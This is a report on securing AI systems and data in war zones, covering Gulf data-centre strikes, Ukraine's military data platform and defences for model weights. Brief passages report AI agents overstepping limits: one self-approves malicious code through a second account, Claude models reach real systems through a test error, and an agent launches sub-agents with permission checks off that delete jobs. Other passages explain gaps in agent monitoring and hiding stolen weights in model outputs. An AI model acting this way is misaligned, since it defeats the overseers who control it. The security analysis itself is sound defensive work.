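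The data consists largely of ordinary and thermal images of airborne objects, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Soldiers gathered it in real conditions, with different sensors, in different weather and at different times of day. Companies use it to train interceptor drones to spot, identify and destroy other drones without a human pilot guiding them all the way. A model trained only on clear daytime images may fail on a foggy night, and a small company would struggle to collect enough examples on its own.

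Only Ukrainian defence developers can apply for access to the Brave1 Dataroom, and they must first complete a security procedure, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. A related platform, Avengers Labs, also admits foreign companies and offers them millions of labelled frames from combat flights. The Dataroom may later be used to share tested algorithms with Ukraine's allies, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*.

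The arrangement protects against the weakness the Mercor breach exposed. If the data stays inside, an intruder who breaks into a small drone company may get that company's code but not the whole library of footage. The ministry can check who comes in and could cut off a company that behaves suspiciously. Developers also get their data from a known source, so they have less reason to use web pictures that someone may have doctored.

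However, the ministry's announcements do not explain whether companies can download any of the data, or what checks a finished model must pass before it leaves. Some models must leave because they are only useful on a drone. When one of those drones crashes behind Russian lines, Russian engineers may be able to recover the model and test what it recognises and what it misses. They would not have the original footage, but they might learn how to disguise their own aircraft. Russian hackers have already stolen a Ukrainian drone's vision software and spent days studying it.

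Bringing the data together also makes the Dataroom a valuable target. Security checks on more than 100 companies will not catch everyone whom Russian intelligence might bribe or threaten, and each new company adds more people to check. Ukraine also depends on Palantir to keep the software working and secure, and on the US government to let Palantir do so.

Russia can influence the data without breaking into any system, because it builds the drones that Ukrainian soldiers film. If it changes their shape, paint or heat signature, a model trained on last year's footage may get worse at finding them. Ukraine therefore has to keep collecting new images and letting developers use them quickly, which leaves less time to check every image and everyone who handles it.

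## What happens when a data centre is in a war zone?

Keeping valuable data in one guarded place, as Ukraine does with its combat footage, makes it harder to steal but means a single missile can destroy more of it. Cloud companies reduce that danger by letting customers spread their data over several buildings, but in March 2026 Iranian drones struck several of Amazon's buildings within a day. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against the public cloud (computing services that anyone can rent).

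### Three data centres in 17 hours

The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. At about 4:30 pm local time the next day, "objects" hit an Amazon data centre in the UAE and started a fire, according to the public outage log of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division. The fire brigade cut the power, including from the backup generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to restore it.

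About 17 hours after that strike, power failed at another Amazon site in the UAE and, within minutes, at one in Bahrain. Amazon later confirmed that drones had hit both Emirati sites directly and that another had struck close to the Bahrain site. Water from the firefighting added to the damage. RUSI places all three strikes on the morning of 1 March, but Amazon's log is probably more reliable on the timing because staff wrote it as the outages happened.

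When one Emirati site failed, Amazon's main storage service kept working normally, and customers who ran their software at several sites in the region were unaffected. After a second site failed, nobody could start a new virtual machine anywhere in the UAE region. Storage and database requests often failed, as did the control panel customers use to manage their systems. The outages disrupted some banking operations, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

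AI services failed too. Amazon's list of disrupted services in both countries includes Bedrock, through which customers rent models from Anthropic and other developers, and SageMaker, which they use to train and run their own. Both were still on the list in mid-November. Amazon's forecasts for the two regions became steadily worse:

| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drone hits one site; Amazon expects repairs to take hours | No damage |
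| 2 March | Drone hits another site; repairs to take at least a day | Drone damages one site; repairs to take at least a day |
| 23 March | Repairs continue | Drone activity disrupts the region again |
| April | Repairs to take several months | More sites fail and the whole region becomes unavailable; repairs to take several months |
| 15 September | Amazon cannot restore data held only in one of the three zones | Amazon cannot restore any data held only in the region |

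Amazon confirmed to The National's *Live updates* (2026) that the 23 March disruption had occurred. At the start of April, Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were fighting a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that the ministry did not name the company and that Amazon would not comment on any specific strike. Amazon said in September that it lost further capacity in Bahrain in April, which fits that report.

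Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military force behind many of the threats, have claimed more strikes than anyone has confirmed. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* reports that they claimed to have hit Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain. Dubai's government called the Oracle story "fake news" on 2 April, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Dubai rejects claims of Iranian attack on data centre* (2026). The Tribune's *UAE* reports that two days later the government confirmed that debris from an intercepted weapon had fallen on the front of Oracle's building. The incident was minor and is not evidence of a successful strike on a data centre.

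The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but they were exchanging fire again by July. On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Altawell (2026) notes in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* that nobody could independently verify this, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports the strike as fact. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been out of service for months, so even a successful strike would have made little immediate difference to customers.

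### Why the backup sites failed together

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, such as the UAE or Bahrain. Each region has at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. The zones are some distance apart, but all are within 100 kilometres of one another, according to *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026).

The short distance lets the zones keep identical copies of live data. When someone makes a payment, a bank's database can record it in one zone, send a copy to another, and wait for confirmation before it approves the payment. A signal takes about a thousandth of a second to travel through 100 kilometres of optical fibre and back. Between the UAE and Germany, the round trip takes at least fifty times as long, which slows down any software that waits for thousands of confirmations. Companies therefore tend to keep live copies nearby and send older ones abroad, if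 they send any.

If a fire shuts down one zone, the cloud company's software redirects requests to the others. Customers who keep copies in those zones can carry on, while everyone else has to start replacement machines from a backup. This only works if the other zones have room. On 1 March Amazon was already warning that demand in those zones might mean customers had to wait longer for machines or accept a different type.

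The system also depends on the zones failing independently. A burst pipe in one building doesn't make a fire 50 kilometres away any more likely, but a government that attacks one data centre may well attack others nearby. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of three zones has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given week, and the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing at least two in the same week is about 3 in a million.

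In a second case, the only danger is an attack on the whole region. It has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given week and, if it happens, a 50% chance of knocking out each zone. Each zone is now safer than before, with a 1-in-2,000 chance of failing. But the chance of losing at least two zones together is also 1 in 2,000, more than 160 times as high as in the first case.

Amazon built its storage service to survive the complete loss of one availability zone (AZ), but it said in September that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". The guards, fences and cameras at its data centres didn't help either, because such measures keep out intruders but do not stop missiles, as Chan points out.

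On 1 March, Amazon told customers who needed to recover quickly to start replacement resources in an unaffected zone or in another region. That advice made sense for an ordinary power cut, but anyone who chose another zone in the same region had a good chance of picking the one that failed the next morning. In a war, a customer who loses one zone should probably start leaving the region at once.

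### How customers moved out

By 2 March Amazon was advising customers to restore their systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe". Customers could do this only if they had a recent backup outside the Gulf. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. Many companies prefer to keep copies in the same region because moving data between regions costs more. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) that copies in different regions are still the cheapest way to protect data.

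A customer with a backup had to start new machines abroad, load the backup onto them, and redirect users and incoming data to them. A company that backed up every night could lose up to a day's records unless it could still read the latest ones from the damaged region. Amazon prioritised repairing the tools customers needed to copy their data out. By 3 March, customers could save new files in the UAE and read them back, but they still had trouble opening files from before the attack.

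Most customers in Amazon's Bahrain region moved out before it failed completely in April. Most customers in the UAE have since restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. Amazon says it has tried every option for recovering the data that remained in Bahrain, so customers who had their only copy there have lost it.

AI developers should find some of this easier than banks do, because they usually have copies of their model weights elsewhere and can answer requests from another region if they have enough spare chips there. Anything that existed only in the Gulf would be harder to replace, such as a model that a local customer had adapted with its own data, or recordings that a contractor had not yet sent abroad.

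Data residency rules made it harder for customers to move their data elsewhere. Amazon told customers to choose a region that met their residency requirements, but a customer that had to keep its data in the UAE might have had none available. It could rely on the surviving zone, ask the regulator for an exception, or break the rule to save the data. RUSI argues that the strikes weaken the case for keeping all of a country's data within its borders. It also asks whether legal systems are flexible enough to let critical services move abroad in an emergency.

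About a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed a law that had kept government data out of the public cloud. Microsoft later reported that Russia had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre in one of its early cruise missile attacks. A company entering a contested region could also prepare early by agreeing in advance with its customers and their regulator on a backup country for their data.

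### The threats to Stargate and other American sites

After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published the Guards' list of "legitimate targets", which included offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. RUSI thinks Iran very probably hit the Emirati data centres on purpose, since its drones can easily hit something that large. It suggests Iran wanted to scare away investors, disrupt daily life, and warn companies that support the American military. Analysts quoted in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) also linked the attacks to AI's growing strategic role.

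The Guards told state media that they wanted to learn how the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon has military customers and hosts Maven, the American targeting system made by Palantir. But RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings it struck were used for any military work. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where each client's software runs, and they can move that software between sites.

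This secrecy also creates a legal problem. The laws of war protect a data centre that serves only civilians, but an attacker may lawfully strike one that also serves an army if the attacker meets certain conditions, including weighing the expected military benefit against the harm to civilians. A hospital that rents servers can't tell whether it shares a building with a military customer that might make the building a lawful target. An AI company could put its defence customers in separate data centres, though this would not deter an attacker who chose the company because it was American.

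In early April the Guards threatened Stargate UAE by name. Their video opened with a blurred satellite view of the site, then switched to sharp night-vision footage, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* reports that a spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of American and Israeli facilities if the United States damaged Iran's power infrastructure.

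The threat was conditional and presumably meant to deter Washington. That doesn't help OpenAI much, because it has no say in whether the American air force bombs an Iranian power station. The video also showed that secrecy does little to protect a computing campus of this size, which needs enormous buildings and power lines that anyone can buy satellite pictures of.

### Hacking during the war

In its log, Amazon attributes the Gulf outages to drones, fire and water, and doesn't mention hackers. RUSI says that American and Israeli attacks on Iran's digital infrastructure have included cyberattacks as well as bombs, but it doesn't identify the targets.

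The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 shows why we should separate what hackers do from what they claim. A group called Predatory Sparrow, which many researchers link to Israel, said it had destroyed data at Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah and then attacked Nobitex, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange. Nobitex confirmed the intrusion, and outside analysts traced about $90 million to addresses from which apparently nobody can retrieve it. Bank Sepah's customers had trouble using its services, but outsiders could not check how much data the hackers had destroyed.

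A hacker with an administrator's password may be able to erase both the data in a Gulf data centre and its backup in Frankfurt, which a drone strike on the data centre would leave intact. In 2012 malware wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, in an attack that American officials blamed on Iran. A company preparing for war in the Gulf therefore needs backups that are far away and that its everyday administrator accounts cannot delete.

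### How a damaged building can expose data

The strikes in the Gulf mainly destroyed data or put it out of reach, but a physical attack can also help someone steal it. One risk is that outsiders gain control of the building, as happened to some extent in the UAE, where the fire brigade decided when the data centre could have electricity. Somebody could use such a moment to remove a drive or attach a device to a server, but this is only an inference, and Amazon has reported no such incident.

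The well-documented rush to migrate data creates another risk. Amazon's list of disrupted services includes CloudTrail, which records who did what in a customer's account, and GuardDuty, which checks for signs of an intruder, so some customers were copying all their data while their usual security tools were unreliable. A tired engineer might leave the new copy open to the internet, as DeepSeek did with its database, or follow fake migration instructions emailed by someone posing as Amazon. These mistakes are plausible, but no confirmed leak shows that they happened in the Gulf.

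The damaged sites also contain drives that Amazon can no longer use to restore its customers' data. These drives may still hold readable fragments, so somebody has to collect and destroy them, but Amazon has not publicly explained what will happen to them. Nothing in Amazon's statements suggests that anyone has seized or stolen equipment, and Iran has not occupied any Emirati or Bahraini territory. A company in Taiwan or near the front in Ukraine has more reason to fear that enemy soldiers will take over its server room.

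Encryption is the main protection in that situation. A captured drive is of little use if the company keeps the key somewhere else. But a company that keeps its only key in the region can lose the ability to decrypt its own backups abroad. The strikes disrupted Amazon's key-management service, among other services.

The power cut also helps an AI company in one way, because a running model sits in the chips' working memory, usually unencrypted, and disappears soon after the electricity goes off. The chips survive if the fire does not reach them, and whoever takes them could use them to run other models. This is one reason governments attach licence conditions to chip exports.

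### Has the war stopped the Gulf's AI plans?

After the strikes, some analysts predicted that insurance would become more expensive, companies would fortify their data centres, and some projects would move elsewhere. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst of technology and the Middle East, argues that the attack did not end the Gulf's AI plans. The two views are partly compatible, since a project can survive and still become slower and more expensive.

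The prediction about insurance is the hardest to check because insurers rarely publish what they charge for a particular site. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so owners have to buy separate cover or bear the risk themselves. A government that badly wants data centres could also promise to pay for the damage.

There is more evidence about fortification. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the country was reviewing its data centres and would "close the gaps that were exposed", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the UAE was revising its data-centre plans because of the attacks. Tom's Hardware reported that by September officials had hinted at underground data centres, and that drone defences near the sites were another option.

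Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in Kansas, told Jones that an underground data centre in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one above ground. At that price, a shelter the size of a city block would cost around $200 million, not including servers, energy and cooling. Hall thinks building underground would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years for a normal data centre.

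Hall has an interest in the subject, and he says building in the Middle East can cost more, depending on the terrain. But a $200 million shelter would add less than 1% to Stargate's $30 billion cost. Stargate would need much more space than one city block, but even ten such shelters would add less than 7%. Delay may be a bigger problem, because AI chips become outdated quickly and customers want computing power now. Cooling and expansion are also harder underground. Jesse Marks, whose argument Jones summarises, would rather protect data centres with the air defences that already cover refineries and desalination plants. That would avoid the digging, but interceptor missiles fired to protect data centres could not then be used to protect the water supply.

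Construction in Abu Dhabi supports Soliman's view. Stargate is part of a campus that is meant to reach five gigawatts. In August the builder, Khazna, said that it had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings, begun installing equipment and still expected to hand over capacity in 2026, according to its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). He also said that the war had not delayed deliveries, because Khazna had bought hundreds of pieces of equipment early and stored them on the site, and that all its existing data centres in the UAE had stayed in operation. Jasmin has good reason to reassure customers, and the two buildings account for only 4% of the campus's planned capacity.

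Tenants have been slower to commit. Tom's Hardware, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease, although it was expected to take about a fifth of the campus. The war may have made OpenAI more cautious, but it can't be the whole explanation, because nine months passed without a signature between the project's announcement in May 2025 and the first drone strike.

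The damage has lasted longer in Bahrain. Amazon says it remains committed to the country but won't give another update until early 2027, while in the UAE it is already replacing damaged equipment. Neither statement means Amazon is leaving, but its customers have had most of a year to settle into other regions, and some may not want to pay for another move.

The war has not ended Emirati demand for American AI or American companies' willingness to supply it. On 2 November OpenAI announced a partnership with G42 and the Emirati state oil company ADNOC, which will use OpenAI's models to plan oil production and assess fields, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But this is a software contract, which commits OpenAI to much less than a long lease on a data centre within range of Iranian drones would.

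## Which technical measures limit what can be stolen?

A company that puts servers in the Gulf, or anywhere else within reach of a capable government, should expect somebody to break in eventually. Many of its defences are therefore meant to limit what an intruder can steal, especially the model weights.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with the model Claude Opus 4, is the most detailed public account of such defences by a leading developer. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own standard and is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters or monitoring. The company added more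 than 100 security controls, most of them standard practice at other security-conscious organisations.

### Fewer people with access, and two to approve

The cheapest protection is to give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose a thief has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of bribing, tricking or coercing any particular person with access. If 50 people have access, the thief has about a 5% chance each year of succeeding with at least one of them. With 2,000 people, the chance is about 86%.

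Most employees can do their jobs without the weights. Someone who sells Claude to banks or tests its Arabic can use the model through the same interface as a customer. If the local police take that person's laptop, they get access to an account, which the company can cancel.

In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an Anthropic API key, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's latest self-assessment on the security blog ai.rud.is. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. They could have done harm with such a model in that time, but they got no weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

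Anthropic also makes people with privileged access to its cloud systems log in again every hour, and it rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. A company with an office in a contested region could leave that office off the approved list. The location rule does not stop an attacker who takes over the computer of an employee in an approved location.

Anthropic employees who need the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission expires automatically. A thief with one stolen account therefore can't reach the weights. If a thief has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of corrupting each person, the chance of corrupting both is one in a million. But the chances are closely related if both people live in a city where the police can pressure them at the same time, so a company should have the second approver in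 another country.

Approval by two accounts is also weaker than approval by two people. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing AI agents without their normal safeguards. One agent hid malicious code inside a real bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. Physical keys make this harder because somebody has to hold each key. They don't help if the second person approves every request without reading it, or if a thief gains control of the approval system.

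### Isolated clusters

An isolated cluster is a group of servers with its own network and only a few guarded connections to the outside. Engineers usually also block outbound traffic by default, so the servers can contact only a short list of approved addresses. Malware inside the cluster then has trouble receiving instructions or sending data out. The tampered LiteLLM software behind the Mercor breach could still have found passwords on such a network, but it probably would have failed to send them to the attackers.

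The servers still need software updates, storage and somewhere to send their logs, and an intruder may send data out through one of those permitted connections. If the servers can write to a public cloud storage service, a thief could open an account there and copy the weights into it. Anthropic therefore also restricts which storage locations its systems can use.

A simple mistake can break the isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an error in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet.

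AI agents make isolation harder because companies now use them inside their most sensitive clusters. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on such a cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

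An agent that can delete jobs by accident might also copy files for an outsider who gives it instructions. Anthropic monitors its agents, but it checks only 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models use tools. In early 2026, an outside tester from the research group METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, where a network has no connection to outside networks. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually need to keep its weights on air-gapped networks. A company could train a model or store a spare copy behind an air gap, but it couldn't use the isolated machines to answer customers over the internet.

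### How slowly can a site let data out?

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It works best for weights because they are so large. Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits. The file contains 8 trillion bits, or about one terabyte. Dividing 8 trillion by the speed of the connection in bits per second gives the number of seconds a thief needs to copy it:

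| Limit on outbound traffic | Time for the whole file | Time if the thief shrinks it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 3 months |

The last column is safer to plan for because a thief can accept a file that takes days to unpack, while developers who compress models usually want them to stay quick to run. Davis Brown and colleagues designed compression methods for this kind of theft and reported shrinking models at least 16-fold with little loss of quality.

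The limit must be enforced by equipment that an intruder on the servers cannot reconfigure. People must also watch the traffic, because a nine-day delay is useless if nobody notices the theft in that time. Anthropic hopes eventually to set limits so low that even an intruder who controls much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. In May 2025 it called the limits it had preliminary. Its August 2026 report lists them among its ten main controls, but the public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which.

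A training cluster can run with almost no outbound traffic, but a site that serves customers has to send out the model's answers. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, and each token takes about 32 bits. One user then needs 1,600 bits a second, and 10,000 simultaneous users need 16 megabits a second. An outbound limit below that would keep customers waiting, but a thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the one-terabyte file in about six days.

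Customers would notice if a thief replaced all their answers with pieces of the weights, but a more careful thief could hide the data in answers that look normal. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word and picks one partly at random, so someone who controls the server can encode the data in those choices.

In 2025 Roy Rinberg and colleagues proposed having a trusted machine recompute answers to check whether the model would really have produced them. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, their method reduced the information a thief could hide in the answers to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. That would make theft more than 200 times slower, so one that would have taken six days would take over three years. The trusted machine needs its own copy of the weights, so a company would want to keep the machine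 outside the contested region. Sending customers' conversations there for checking could break data residency rules.

A site in a contested region can often have a stricter limit because it serves fewer people. For 100 simultaneous users, the answers need only 160 kilobits a second, and at that speed the one-terabyte file would take more than a year and a half to transfer. Images, speech and video need far more capacity, so a company might offer only text from its most exposed site.

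Egress limits don't stop someone from carrying drives out of the building, and they do little to protect smaller files. At 100 kilobits a second, someone could copy out a 10-megabyte folder of research notes in only 13 minutes. A strict limit would also have prevented Amazon's customers in the Gulf from copying their data out quickly when they had to in an emergency. A company can avoid this conflict by storing customers' data on separate machines from the weights, which don't need to be rescued if the company has another copy at home.

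### Encryption with the keys held abroad

A company can protect the weights on stolen drives by encrypting them and holding the key in another country. Each server fetches the key over the network when it starts. If soldiers are approaching or the host government turns hostile, the company can stop issuing the key.

A running server is harder to protect because its memory usually holds both the decryption key and the readable weights. The company can make the server request permission every few hours and erase its memory if it gets no answer. But a damaged undersea cable could then shut down the service for everyone in the region. A longer interval would keep the service running during short outages, but it would give anyone who seized the building more time with a working machine.

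Recent advances in AI have also raised doubts about encryption. On 2 December 2026 the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah. The NSA and other American officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards.

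An AI company can't tell how much this weakens the protection of its stored files without knowing which standards are affected. A thief can also keep an encrypted file until somebody finds a way to read it. This is more dangerous for customers' conversations than for model weights, because a medical record or an informant's name can stay sensitive for decades, while today's best model may be ordinary in two years.

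### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing aims to protect weights while a server is using them. The processor runs the model in a sealed area that is designed to keep out even the machine's administrator, and encrypts data from that area before writing it to the server's main memory. Before sending the key for the weights, the AI company uses a process called attestation to check that the sealed area is genuine and running the right software.

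The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes the information needed to check its signatures. When the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software in the sealed area, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. The AI company sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.

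The company's key server, which can be in another country, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the server sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only the sealed area can read it. The model can then run without the data centre's operator getting a readable copy.

Confidential computing stops a dishonest technician from using an administrator's password to copy the weights out of memory. However, the approved software may have a flaw, and attestation would only confirm that the flawed version was running. The operator can still switch the machine off, and the AI company has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked using confidential computing for important AI components as the fourth-highest priority in AI security.

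### What if the operator has physical access?

In 2025 academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat confidential computing. Three projects, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, each placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory. They exploited compromises that chipmakers had made to keep memory encryption fast. The Battering RAM device, built by a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium, cost about $50. The TEE.fail team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, spent less than $1,000 on equipment that worked with the newer DDR5 server memory.

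TEE.fail showed that a physical attack can recover secret attestation keys and could also undermine the confidential mode of Nvidia's AI chips. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer look protected, so that the AI company sends it the key for the weights. Intel and AMD, whose processors the researchers attacked, said their protections were not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

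Confidential computing is still useful against hackers who break in remotely, and against technicians who have passwords but no chance to open the server. It is much weaker against the operator of the whole data centre, who can work on the machine for as long as necessary. Attestation can show which chip sent a reply, but not who has physical access to that chip.

A company in that position would also need physical control, for example through its own guards, locked cages, and cameras monitored from abroad. It could register the individual chips at each site and refuse to send keys to any others. These precautions make an attack harder, but the operator still controls the building, and the host government may be able to order the guards to leave. If the company cannot accept that risk, it should keep its most valuable weights elsewhere and assume that the operator could eventually obtain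 any model installed there.

A longer-term idea is to put the weights in a secure module, which is specialised, tamper-resistant hardware. Banks already use similar devices to perform calculations with encryption keys without ever releasing them, and many of these devices erase the key if someone tries to open the case. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a secure weight module eighth in importance.

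Engineers still have to design and build a secure module suitable for large AI models. The modules banks use protect keys that fit in a few lines of text, while a frontier model can occupy a terabyte and has to move quickly between many chips that run hot and use a lot of power. A module that only stored the weights would leave them exposed as soon as ordinary chips loaded them, so it would probably have to contain the chips as well. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because attackers could still train their own model on the protected model's outputs.

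### Do a cloud provider's employees count as insiders?

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' staff are physically close to the weights. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this put Anthropic in breach of its own security policy. The post started a debate with two Anthropic employees about who counts as an "insider".

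The policy at the time promised strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups and "corporate espionage teams". It excluded state hackers who specifically targeted Anthropic, and "sophisticated insiders". It defined sophisticated insiders as those who had, or could request, access to systems that processed the weights.

Habryka pointed out that a senior executive at one of the cloud companies could order a team to steal the weights. With the executive's help, the team could get physical access to the right machines and alter the access logs. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He considered these people corporate spies, whom Anthropic had promised to stop, and didn't think they could reasonably be called insiders.

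Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent controls, such as audit logs, protections against insiders and approval for access to models. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy because it involved insiders. He cited guidance from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which seemed to support a definition of "insider" that goes beyond a company's own employees. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

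The definition greatly affects how many people count as sophisticated insiders. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's version would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had expected from reading the policy. Karnofsky disagreed, saying he meant people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom worked at Anthropic. But this clarification strengthened part of Habryka's case, because a cloud technician who can reach a server without permission to see its weights would then not be a sophisticated insider, and the policy's exclusion would not apply. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it very hard to get the weights out, but he wasn't confident.

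Karnofsky's broad category makes sense to a security engineer, because a host's employees and a company's own staff pose many of the same problems. It is less suitable for a public promise, which many readers will interpret more narrowly. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy. Version 3.0 of the policy, which followed in 2026, requires protection against insider threats, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. But thezvi considers the new policy a plan that Anthropic can change, with no firm commitments.

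Habryka himself estimated only about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider attempted theft worth the risk within a year. The companies would risk a huge scandal and the loss of their other customers' trust. A state-owned operator in a contested region might have less to lose, particularly if its government ordered the theft and protected it afterwards. An AI company should therefore decide before signing a hosting contract whether its security promises cover the operator's technicians and executives, and the officials who can give them orders.

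### How secure are OpenAI and Anthropic?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. SL3 is not meant to stop the intelligence services of a leading cyber power. According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report.

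Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In an undated talk called *Security*, the researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few of the most advanced might be starting on some SL4 measures. She stressed that none of this was public. The three accounts agree fairly well, although outsiders can't check the assessments behind any of them.

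Anthropic's documents also make the rating plausible. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders with real access, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes insiders who can reach the systems that process weights. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Anthropic may have added protections beyond its standard, so this doesn't prove the Financial Times is right.

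Anthropic's *Risk Report*, its self-assessment from August 2026, says that the company's protections are designed to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to ai.rud.is, the report excludes sophisticated insiders and state hackers with new chains of zero-days, and says that no frontier AI developer can currently withstand such attackers. Anthropic can see its competitors' defences only from outside, but its claim is consistent with RAND's view in 2024 that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, was not yet achievable.

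Anthropic also gives reasons to expect the problem to get harder. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences. Developers are also using new data centres from more providers, some with weaker security than others, which should especially concern a company expanding into a region where it has little experience. Finally, better protection against other forms of copying makes the weights more attractive to steal. A competitor that can no longer distil Claude by collecting its reasoning through false accounts has more reason to want the model itself.

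### What better security costs

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to improve security. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, and the delay was at least six weeks. Anthropic also wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry needed to slow down enough to proceed safely, but that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

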